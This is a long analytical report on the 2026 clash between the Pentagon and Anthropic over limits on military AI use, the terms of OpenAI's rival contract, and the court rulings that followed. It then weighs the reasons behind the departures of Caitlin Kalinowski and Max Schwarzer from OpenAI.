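# The Departures of Caitlin Kalinowski and Max Schwarzer from OpenAI and the Contest with Anthropic for AI Talent in 2026

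## What did the Pentagon ask for, and how did Anthropic and OpenAI answer?

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed to deploy its AI models on the classified networks of the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). A few hours earlier the Pentagon had broken with OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which would not let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. In the days that followed, Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research at OpenAI, left for Anthropic, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware work, resigned. The Wall Street Journal saw their departures as a reminder that values often matter more than money to the most sought-after AI staff. Testing that claim requires examining the dispute first, because the two companies professed nearly the same limits and it is not immediately obvious what there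 was to object to.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, founded the company in 2021 with other former OpenAI employees. Anthropic sells Claude, a large language model trained on vast amounts of text. Claude can answer questions, write software and, with the right tools, carry out tasks on its own. OpenAI, whose chief executive is Sam Altman, sells similar models, and the two companies compete for customers and researchers.

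### Anthropic's two red lines

Anthropic was an early and fairly willing military supplier. Amodei noted in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that it was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The fullest record of the relationship is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), from the lawsuit that ended it, which relies mostly on facts neither side disputed. According to the order, defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

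Anthropic's terms were looser for military users than for ordinary customers. Military users could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, certain kinds of intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Throughout, the terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and strike targets with no person making the decision. People on all sides came to call these two prohibitions Anthropic's red lines.

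Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its red lines on the Pentagon and could not see what military users typed into Claude. The version for national security customers logged a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the logging could not block anything.

Anthropic gave a separate reason for each limit. On weapons, it said Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, it argued that AI changes what a government can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Officials may be able to lawfully obtain separate databases of people's movements, purchases and contacts, and a model that can read and combine them makes it practical to compile a file on everyone. Better models would resolve the objection about weapons, but only new law would resolve the one about surveillance.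 As a further reason for refusing, Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. According to Judge Lin, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause permitting the military and its contractors "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two red lines. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

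Pentagon officials denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic feared. Their chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. Common Dreams quoted him calling claims to the contrary "fake". If the Pentagon wanted neither, it is unclear why it refused to say so in the contract.

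The officials argued that Congress, the courts and an elected president set the limits on American military force, and that a supplier that adds its own limits takes a share of that authority without answering to voters. Hegseth wrote that the nation's "unelected tech executives" would not determine the fate of its armed forces. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, complained of terms that would constrain the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law". He also had a practical objection. By his account, which Judge Lin quoted, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a defence of the Pentagon from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, described the problem as the "operational uncertainty"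 that follows when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

In his public statement, Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. In private, he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The dispute was therefore about whether a condition of sale amounts to a veto over military decisions. If the buyer can go elsewhere, the condition looks like an ordinary refusal to sell a product for a given purpose. But Claude was by then embedded in classified systems, and the Pentagon later gave itself six months to remove it, which suggests that the Pentagon could not easily switch suppliers.

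Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and he took this as a sign that the company might one day disable its software. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir, a data-analysis company, and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Judge Lin noted that the record did not show whether the executive's concern was moral, legal or merely technical. Lin also noted that Amodei had assured the Pentagon, before it acted against Anthropic, that the company had no objection to the use.

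### From ultimatum to lawsuit

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and would stop it from working with the military or anyone connected to the military. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. As Judge Lin later observed, these threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

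Common Dreams, citing CBS News, reported that Pentagon officials sent what they called their best and final offer on the night of 25 February. Amodei rejected it the next day, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede", and the company said the new contract language had made "virtually no progress" on either red line, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic added that it was not walking away from the talks.

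At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. OpenAI's agreement followed that evening.

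The negotiation with Anthropic continued. Michael signed a four-page memorandum on 2 March that described the company as hostile and an unacceptable threat, and Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal. A day or two later (the two courts that have examined the matter give different dates), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation, and the company estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

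### What OpenAI signed

On 28 February, OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which included extracts from the contract and listed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring of citizens. The first two match Anthropic's. OpenAI said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, "including Anthropic's".

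The contract first gives the Pentagon the permission it had wanted from Anthropic, to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. It then sets limits on that use.

The contract bars the Pentagon from using the models to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, or to make other high-stakes decisions that require a human's approval under the same authorities. It also cites the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 (dated 25 January 2023), which requires the military to rigorously test any AI in such systems before deploying it.

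On surveillance, the contract requires intelligence work with private information to comply with a list of existing rules:

- the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches;
- the National Security Act of 1947, which set up the modern intelligence system;
- the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which governs spying for foreign intelligence inside the United States;
- Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that regulates the intelligence agencies;
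- Pentagon directives that demand a defined foreign intelligence purpose.

The military may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". It may use the system for domestic law enforcement only as far as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police, and other laws allow.

Both passages rely on limits set outside the contract. The weapons clause applies only where another rule already requires human control, so it adds no requirement of its own. The word "unconstrained" leaves room for monitoring under constraints, and those constraints come from the listed authorities. The two passages therefore prohibit little that was legal in February 2026.

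OpenAI relied at least as much on how it would deliver the models. It runs them only in the cloud, where it controls what it calls the safety stack. This consists of the model's trained refusals and separate classifiers, which are smaller programs that screen requests and answers for forbidden uses. OpenAI does not install models on "edge" devices, such as the computers inside a drone or a vehicle, and it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed there. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers stay "in the loop". The company can update its classifiers, and it can end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

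OpenAI also said that if the government later loosened the surveillance and weapons laws, the Pentagon would not gain new permissions to use the models, because the contract refers to those laws "as they exist today". But the published extracts contain no sentence to that effect, and only the weapons directive is cited with the date of a particular version.

### The additions of 2 March

The agreement drew heavy criticism over the weekend, including from OpenAI's own employees. Altman conceded that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". On Monday 2 March, OpenAI announced new language for the agreement that it had worked out with the Pentagon.

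One new clause says that the military shall not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with the Fourth Amendment and the two intelligence statutes. The other states the Pentagon's understanding that this limit forbids deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". That last phrase matters most because data brokers sell location histories and much else, and a government that buys such records may avoid the warrant it would need to seize them. Unlike the February text, the March text mentions purchased data, so it covers a practice that a promise only to obey the law might well have allowed.

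OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, would not use the company's services without a new agreement. The two clauses that OpenAI published as new contract language do not include this assurance, so outsiders cannot tell whether it binds the Pentagon as those clauses do.

### How close was this to what Anthropic had wanted?

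The two companies' positions on surveillance ended up fairly close. By 2 March, OpenAI had a prohibition on domestic surveillance that specifically mentioned purchased data, the sort of case where Anthropic thought existing law fell short. But OpenAI's clauses cover "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, while Anthropic had specifically worried that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". The new prohibition also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", and lawyers could argue over whether that phrase restates the ban or narrows it.

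Anthropic and OpenAI remained far apart on weapons. Anthropic wanted a flat prohibition until the technology was good enough. OpenAI accepted a prohibition that depends on the Pentagon's own policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite, and the March additions did not change this. OpenAI's stronger argument is its cloud-only design, which constrains use in a drone that has to work when the enemy jams its communications. The design is less of a constraint on a weapon with a dependable link to a distant data centre, where the contract and the safety stack would have to provide the restriction.

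OpenAI's terms were more weakly worded than Anthropic's, but by its own description it had more ways to check whether the Pentagon kept to them. OpenAI criticised other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. Judge Lin's findings support that criticism in Anthropic's case, because its military terms relied on a written promise from the customer that Anthropic could not check.

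Critics thought the weaker wording was decisive. Hegseth had just punished one company for insisting on two limits, and within hours he signed with another that claimed to have secured the same two. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *All Lawful Use* recounted that observers inferred OpenAI's safeguards must be weaker or, at worst, "completely toothless". The Intercept (2026) judged that OpenAI's "muddled messaging" that week had only raised more questions about how far the company would go for the government. Amodei, the head of the losing competitor, was harsher in an internal memorandum that he wrote hours after the loss and that leaked in early March. He called the safeguards "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon said about them "straight up lies".

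OpenAI replied that it was "confident" that the contract, the law, the cloud-only design, the classifiers and the cleared staff together ruled out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. It said it did not know why Anthropic had failed to get the same deal. It had asked the Pentagon to offer these terms to every AI company, and it opposed designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Outsiders cannot settle which reading is right, since OpenAI published only extracts and the use is classified. Critics were right to point out a weakness in the layered defence. A classifier can flag a request that looks like tracking a person, but it cannot easily determine whether the person is a lawful foreign target or whether an officer has the authority he claims. When the answer is unclear, someone at OpenAI has to decide whether to confront the customer, and everyone there had just seen what happened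 to Anthropic when it did so. But the critics' inference from Hegseth's behaviour is weaker than it looks. If the Pentagon objected chiefly to a private company's claim to set limits, it could accept nearly the same limits from a supplier that phrased them as existing law. An OpenAI employee who read the published terms carefully in the first week of March could have reached either conclusion.

### Two courts, two answers

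Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had invoked two laws. Section 3252 of the military code lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems when an "adversary" may sabotage them or "maliciously introduce unwanted function". The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines the risk more broadly. Congress assigned challenges under the 2018 act to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The rest of the case went to Judge Lin in San Francisco.

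Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, denied it a hearing and exceeded its authority under section 3252. Officials had at first warned that Anthropic could shut Claude off during an operation. Government lawyers later backed away from that claim because the company has no access to a model once it is deployed. They instead cited the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

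The government's best point was that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without publicity. Judge Lin answered by citing the government's own filings, which argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, so signing would not have removed the risk either. She also stressed that the Pentagon had tolerated the red lines for two years without calling them a security risk, raised the idea only after the dispute became public, and acted the day after Amodei's statement. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported on 3 September that the Pentagon stood by the blacklist, although the administration was not entirely united on the company.

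The D.C. Circuit had leaned toward the government from the start, declining on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while the case ran. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military technology during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing on 19 May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, focused on trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

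On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, whose opinion Bot Mutiny quoted at length, read the 2018 act to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. He accepted that Anthropic shaped Claude "with noble intentions" but held that the definition applies whatever the company's motive. He found that Anthropic's lack of a kill switch did not help its case, because each new version of Claude involves new training and the Pentagon cannot use systems "trapped in amber". On free speech, he found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, not because it advocated AI regulation.

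Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" requires deception or subversion because it appears alongside verbs such as "sabotage". In her view, Congress did not mean the law to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, made the related argument that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key terms when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

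The two rulings disagree mainly about the government's motive. Judge Lin held that the government punished Anthropic for its public statements, while the D.C. Circuit held that it acted because the company refused to sign. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, a narrower law. Anthropic has won relief from the sweeping orders of 27 February and from the designation under section 3252, but the designation under the 2018 act remains in force.

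On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the majority had given the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

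## Who is Caitlin Kalinowski, and why did she resign?

On 7 March 2026, eight days after the Pentagon deal, hardware engineer Caitlin Kalinowski announced that she had resigned from OpenAI. Her posts that day made clear that the deal was the reason. She did not name a new employer.

### Laptops, headsets and robots

Kalinowski worked at Apple from 2007 to the end of 2012. She was a technical lead on the MacBook Air and Mac Pro, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026). In 2013 she joined Facebook, now Meta, where she spent most of the next decade working on virtual reality headsets in its Oculus division. In a podcast interview (Lenny's Newsletter, *Why we're at the beginning of the AI hardware boom*, 2026), she recalled redesigning one headset, the Quest 2, almost entirely to lower its price. In her last job at Meta, she spent nearly two and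 a half years leading the development of Orion, a pair of glasses that lay digital images over the wearer's view. Meta showed the prototype in September 2024.

She moved to OpenAI that November. Mobile World Live quoted her LinkedIn announcement that she would initially focus on "robotics work and partnerships". Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons* that she worked under Aditya Ramesh, a vice president of research whose group builds AI systems that simulate the physical world. The robotics effort included a laboratory in San Francisco where about 100 people collected data to train a robotic arm in household tasks. Kalinowski later explained OpenAI's interest in robotics by saying that people in the AI laboratories expect progress in what AI can do "behind a keyboard" to level off at some point, and see the physical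 world as the next frontier.

### What she said

In her resignation post of fewer than 80 words, she expressed regret about leaving the robotics team and granted that AI "has an important role in national security". But she was worried about "surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight" and "lethal autonomy without human authorization", meaning weapons that kill without a person's approval.

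These are close to Anthropic's red lines, but they differ on surveillance. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance even where existing law might permit it. Kalinowski's phrase is about surveillance without a judge's involvement. Read literally, it covers a small operation without a warrant but not a large one that a court has approved. The wording of a social media post may not be exact, but she seems to have been more concerned with court oversight than with scale.

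She wrote only that both uses "deserved more deliberation than they got". She did not accuse OpenAI of crossing either line or claim that the contract allowed it to. "This was about principle, not people," she added, and expressed "deep respect" for Sam Altman and his team.

In a reply to another post, she wrote more bluntly that the "announcement was rushed without the guardrails defined" and called this a "governance concern first and foremost", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's robotics hardware lead resigns following deal with the Department of Defense* (2026). Governance here means how a company makes decisions, including what it settles before committing itself and who can slow it down. Her wording allows for other, secondary concerns, but she did not list any.

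She said more in the podcast interview, which came out on 17 May. When the host, Lenny Rachitsky, asked why she had left, she cited the speed of the decision, the governance and the "lack of defined guardrails" around the announcement. She said that what the executives she counted as friends did "isn't good and isn't right". That is stronger than anything in her resignation post, and it makes her complaint moral as well as procedural. She also said she could not stay "because you don't know what's going to happen next time".

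Kalinowski told Rachitsky that she wanted a "third path" between going along with an employer and a "scorched earth" exit. She hoped her decision would make it easier for others to talk about their own boundaries. She chose the timing of the post less deliberately, because she expected the press to report her departure anyway and wanted to speak first.

Kalinowski did not say whether anyone had consulted her about the deal or whether she had objected internally before she resigned, and she told Rachitsky that she could not discuss internal company matters. As a hardware manager in the robotics division, she may well have had no part in the talks with the Pentagon. Her statement that OpenAI deliberated too little is therefore an insider's judgement without published detail to support it. But Altman himself confirmed the haste, saying that the deal was "definitely rushed", as The Next Web noted.

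Kalinowski may have felt some pull away from OpenAI in any case. She told Rachitsky that she looks for "zero to one" work, which means building something that does not yet exist, and that this generally takes her somewhere new. But she had been at OpenAI for only 16 months, much less time than she spent at Apple, on virtual reality or on Orion, and the robots were nowhere near finished. OpenAI disputed her title and defended the deal, but did not publicly dispute her reason for leaving. Her own explanation is the most plausible one available. She did not mention pay in her resignation post or her answer to Rachitsky, so neither shows how much money she gave up for the principle.

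### Did she object to military work?

Kalinowski's views in the interview make it very unlikely that she resigned to protest working with the armed forces. She argued that the United States should "invest a lot more in drones than in aircraft carriers" and rebuild its manufacturing for military security. She pointed to Ukraine, where engineers update drones daily, and worried that shooting down a missile costs more than launching one. She wanted military suppliers to depend less on foreign parts. She also spoke warmly of her friend Palmer Luckey, who founded Oculus and later co-founded the weapons maker Anduril, and said the country needs "a lot more" companies of that kind.

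"I've chosen not to work for companies that create lethal technology," Kalinowski said, adding that it is good that other people are willing to. When she explained her resignation, she did not argue that the Pentagon deal brought OpenAI too close to that limit, though the contract lets the military use the models for all lawful purposes, which can include planning an attack.

Her job also had a more specific connection to the dispute, although this too is an inference. She told Rachitsky that the motor that spins a drone's rotor is essentially the same technology as the one that moves a robot's arm. OpenAI had offered its cloud-only design as an assurance against autonomous weapons, but a robotics programme aims to put AI into machines that move. If OpenAI succeeded at that, a later agreement with the Pentagon could raise the question of lethal autonomy much more directly than the first did.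 Her worry about "next time" would then have had a basis in her own team's work.

Her outside work also suggests that she has no general objection to serving the state. She joined the board of Axon, which sells Taser stun weapons and body cameras to police forces, in August 2019 (Rivers, 2019, *Axon Adds Facebook Exec Caitlin Kalinowski to Board*). Shareholders re-elected her for another year on 28 May 2026, less than three months after she left OpenAI. Axon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, records about 60.2 million votes for her and 0.9 million against.

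Kalinowski objected to how OpenAI made this deal. She thought the haste was serious enough to resign over because of the two uses she named.

### How senior was she?

Many outlets overstated Kalinowski's seniority. Reuters' *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026) called her "head of robotics and consumer hardware". The Next Web said she had joined OpenAI to lead a division of that name.

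In a statement that The Decoder added to *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026) on 9 March, OpenAI objected that Kalinowski was "not the head of all robotics". The company said she had been responsible for hardware and operations within the robotics division, but was not a researcher and did not lead robotics engineering. Ramesh led the division, and Peter Welinder led a separate one for consumer hardware.

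Engadget had already corrected its story on 8 March, changing "head of robotics" to "robotics hardware lead". The Decoder put OpenAI's statement at the top of its page but left the phrase "hardware and robotics chief" in the article below. NPR instead described her as a "member of technical staff", in a story that Michigan Public carried as *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). That job title reveals little about her seniority, because AI companies give it to engineers and researchers at very different levels.

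Although OpenAI had an obvious interest in making the loss look small, its description of her role agrees with Goldman's report on the day she resigned that Kalinowski led hardware and robotics operations teams and had been hired to work under Ramesh. It also agrees with her own modest claim in the interview that she was "able to help build a robotics program". "Robotics hardware lead" seems about right. The post was senior, one level below vice president, but she ran neither OpenAI's robotics research nor its consumer devices. OpenAI told Engadget that it had no plans to replace her.

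Her rank and profession matter for any argument about what the most sought-after AI staff want, because companies have bid mainly for researchers. Kalinowski said that hardware "never paid the same as these other careers", although she found that everyone was suddenly asking about it. A hardware manager's resignation on principle may be weak evidence of how a researcher would respond to a far larger offer.

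### Were the guardrails undefined?

OpenAI also addressed her objections. A spokesperson said the agreement "creates a workable path" for responsible national security uses while making clear the company's red lines of "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons". The company recognised that people have "strong views" and promised to keep discussing the issues with employees, government and civil society.

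This summary of the red lines is broader than OpenAI's version of 28 February, which listed only *mass* domestic surveillance and the *directing* of autonomous weapons. The reply also defended the terms of the deal, while Kalinowski had complained mostly about how OpenAI arrived at them.

Her charge that OpenAI made the announcement "without the guardrails defined" can be checked against the dates. OpenAI announced the deal on Friday 27 February, published extracts from the contract the next day, and added language on surveillance on Monday 2 March, five days before Kalinowski announced her resignation.

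The extracts of 28 February contain limits on both weapons and surveillance, so Kalinowski was wrong if she meant that the deal had no guardrails at all. Those limits may be weak, but the company is unlikely to have invented them overnight.

Her criticism is better supported if she meant that the important wording was still unsettled when OpenAI announced the deal. The terms did not expressly bar intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, or mention purchased data, until the additions of 2 March. An agency may be able to obtain purchased data with no "judicial oversight". On surveillance, the first of her two lines, OpenAI was still working out the terms with the Pentagon three days after it had announced the deal.

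The additions changed nothing on the second line, and the weapons clause still depends on the Pentagon's own policy. Whether that counts as "undefined" is debatable, because the clause sets a limit but lets the Pentagon decide what that limit is.

OpenAI fixed the contract's surveillance language within a weekend, but that did not address Kalinowski's complaint, which was about governance. Once a company has signed, it can tighten the terms only if the customer agrees. The Pentagon did agree, but OpenAI could not have known on 27 February that it would, and employees had no guarantee that it would agree again. Kalinowski has not said when she decided to resign, which weakens the objection that she left after the fix.

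Still, I would not rely on timing alone. A company can negotiate good terms quickly, and a long negotiation can end in vague terms, as Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon might have. OpenAI's own dissatisfaction with the first version is better evidence for Kalinowski's view.

### After OpenAI

Kalinowski wrote after resigning that she was "taking a little time" but remained focused on "building responsible physical AI", Michigan Public reported. Rachitsky called her a "free agent" when the interview came out in mid-May. She called OpenAI "an amazing company" and credited Altman with pushing her to think on a much larger scale. She had good reason to be polite about OpenAI while looking for her next job in a small industry, though her resignation post had been just as courteous.

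*Former OpenAI Robotics Head Caitlin Kalinowski Joins Anthropic*, an anonymous, undated item on the news aggregator Daily News that was online by 11 August 2026, reports that she joined Anthropic as a member of the technical staff "to conduct research". That would be a change of profession, since her former employer stressed that she was not a researcher. The item's references section is empty, and there is no known confirmation from Kalinowski, Anthropic or an established news outlet. The report should therefore not count as evidence that the dispute drew her to OpenAI's rival. Even if it is true, she joined Anthropic months after resigning in March, when she left OpenAI without announcing another job.

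## Did Max Schwarzer leave OpenAI because of the Pentagon deal?

Max Schwarzer announced on 3 March 2026 that he was leaving OpenAI for Anthropic, four days after the Pentagon deal and four days before Kalinowski's resignation. Kalinowski said publicly that she left because of the deal. Schwarzer did not mention it, but several news outlets linked his departure to the deal. They may have been right, but his account and his career suggest that he had begun to think about leaving well before OpenAI signed.

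### What he did at OpenAI

Schwarzer ran post-training, the stage after a model's initial training in which it learns to follow instructions, reason and behave as intended. His speciality is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring system grades each one, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grade can come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

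The older method is to have the model copy correct answers from a prepared dataset. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that copying does not always teach a model which answers are "genuinely good, useful and appropriate" to a person.

Reinforcement learning is hard to do with a very large model. The model has to generate huge numbers of answers during training, which ties up expensive computers, and a careless scoring rule can teach it to collect points without solving the problem. Only a few companies can afford training on this scale, and they publish little about how they do it. People mostly learn to do it by working at one of them, so the companies recruit from each other. Meta hired Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, during a hiring spree in which it offered as much as $300 million over four years, according to *Big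 AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

Schwarzer did his doctorate at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, where he worked on making reinforcement learning work with less practice. In 2023 he and his colleagues published a system that matched human players at Atari video games after a comparable amount of play. Schwarzer wrote on his personal website that this let him end his "love-hate relationship" with the Atari test. He joined OpenAI in November 2023, a few months before he completed his doctorate.

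At OpenAI, Schwarzer worked on the Strawberry team, which built o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one that works through a problem in steps before answering). He led post-training for o1 and its successor, o3. He took charge of the whole post-training team in March 2025 and became a vice president of research that September. His team's later models included GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3-Codex.

Unlike Kalinowski, Schwarzer was the sort of researcher the companies were bidding for. But some of the press inflated his rank too. The Stack's *Research chief leaves OpenAI as Altman battles Pentagon fallout* gave him a title that fits Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, much better.

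### What he gave as his reasons

Schwarzer announced the move in a post on X, which The Times of India's *OpenAI VP leaves hours after Sam Altman's Pentagon deal, joins Anthropic* reproduced at length. Much of the post is appreciative. He wrote that he was "incredibly proud" of the work, recalled that o1-preview had begun as one of his own trial runs, and thanked Altman, Chen and two other leaders for their support.

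The reasons Schwarzer gave for leaving OpenAI were about his job. After a year in charge of post-training, he was "longing to start fresh and return to IC research work", meaning technical work as an individual contributor, who does not manage others. He wrote that he had been thinking about this "for quite some time" and believed his team could succeed without him.

Schwarzer gave several reasons for choosing Anthropic. He wanted to "get back into the weeds in RL [reinforcement learning] research". Many of the people he most trusted and respected had gone there over the previous couple of years, and he looked forward to working with them again and "supporting my friends there at this important time". Anthropic's "talent, research taste and values" had also impressed him (research taste is a good sense of which problems are worth pursuing).

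Schwarzer did not mention the Pentagon, surveillance, weapons or any OpenAI decision he disliked. If he alluded to the dispute at all, it was with the word "values" or the phrase about his friends.

Schwarzer mentioned values last, after talent and research taste, and did not suggest that OpenAI's values were worse. He may have meant Anthropic's stance on military contracts, since the company had just given up a large customer over what it called its values. But he could also have meant its emphasis on safety, which Anthropic had promoted since 2021 and which many people admired before the dispute over military contracts.

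The phrase "at this important time" is more suggestive. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on the day Schwarzer posted, and Schwarzer almost certainly knew that his friends' company was in trouble. But AI researchers describe almost any moment as important, and the phrase would not have stood out in another month.

Even if Schwarzer was referring to the dispute, the phrase is evidence of solidarity with Anthropic more than of protest against the deal. He would have been writing about Anthropic's predicament, not OpenAI's conduct, and he could have wanted to help friends whom the government was punishing without believing that OpenAI was wrong to sign. OpenAI itself opposed the designation.

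### Four days, not hours

The Times of India claimed in its headline that Schwarzer left "hours after" the deal. *VP of Research Max Schwarzer Departs for Anthropic Amidst Pentagon Contract Controversy* (2026), an article on an AI news site, dated his post to 3 March but still placed it "mere hours after" OpenAI formalised the partnership.

OpenAI struck the deal on Friday 27 February, the date of Goldman's report *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (2026). Schwarzer posted four days later, on Tuesday 3 March, so it is wrong to say he did so within hours of the deal. "Hours" could be roughly right only if counted from the additions to the deal on Monday 2 March. But those additions tightened the limits on surveillance, so they would be an odd reason to resign.

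Schwarzer announced his move four days after the deal, not "hours after" as some outlets wrote, and the longer gap makes it more plausible that the deal was the cause. Those outlets presumably meant to suggest that the deal drove him out, but hardly anyone decides to leave, finds a job at a competitor and announces it in a single evening. Four days could be enough, because Schwarzer had friends at Anthropic, and a company short of reinforcement learning specialists could make him an offer over a weekend.

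If the deal prompted his move, he still had only one full working day between the deal and his post to agree terms with Anthropic and tell his managers. He may have had slightly longer, since a vice president could have heard about the Pentagon talks before the public did. Goldman reported that OpenAI held an all-staff meeting a few hours before it struck the deal.

Kalinowski took eight days to announce her resignation and had no new employer to name, which is how someone reacting to a surprise might well leave. Schwarzer had his next job settled in half that time, which makes it more likely that he and Anthropic were already talking.

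### Did the deal cause the move, hasten it or play no part?

Schwarzer's wish to return to research explains why he gave up a management job, but he could presumably have asked for a research post at OpenAI. His friends and his admiration for Anthropic explain why he left the company. None of these reasons explains why he left that particular week, but the Pentagon deal might.

The best evidence that the Pentagon deal caused Schwarzer's move would be that he first spoke with Anthropic after 27 February, objected to the contract in messages to colleagues, or said in an interview that he would have stayed if Altman had not signed. No such evidence is public, and he has given no known interview about the move.

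Schwarzer's silence about the deal counts a little against this explanation, since Kalinowski soon showed that a senior employee could cite the deal as her reason for leaving and stay courteous to everyone involved. But Schwarzer was joining Anthropic, while she was not going to a competitor. The same criticism from him would have looked like part of Anthropic's campaign, so he had good reason not to make it.

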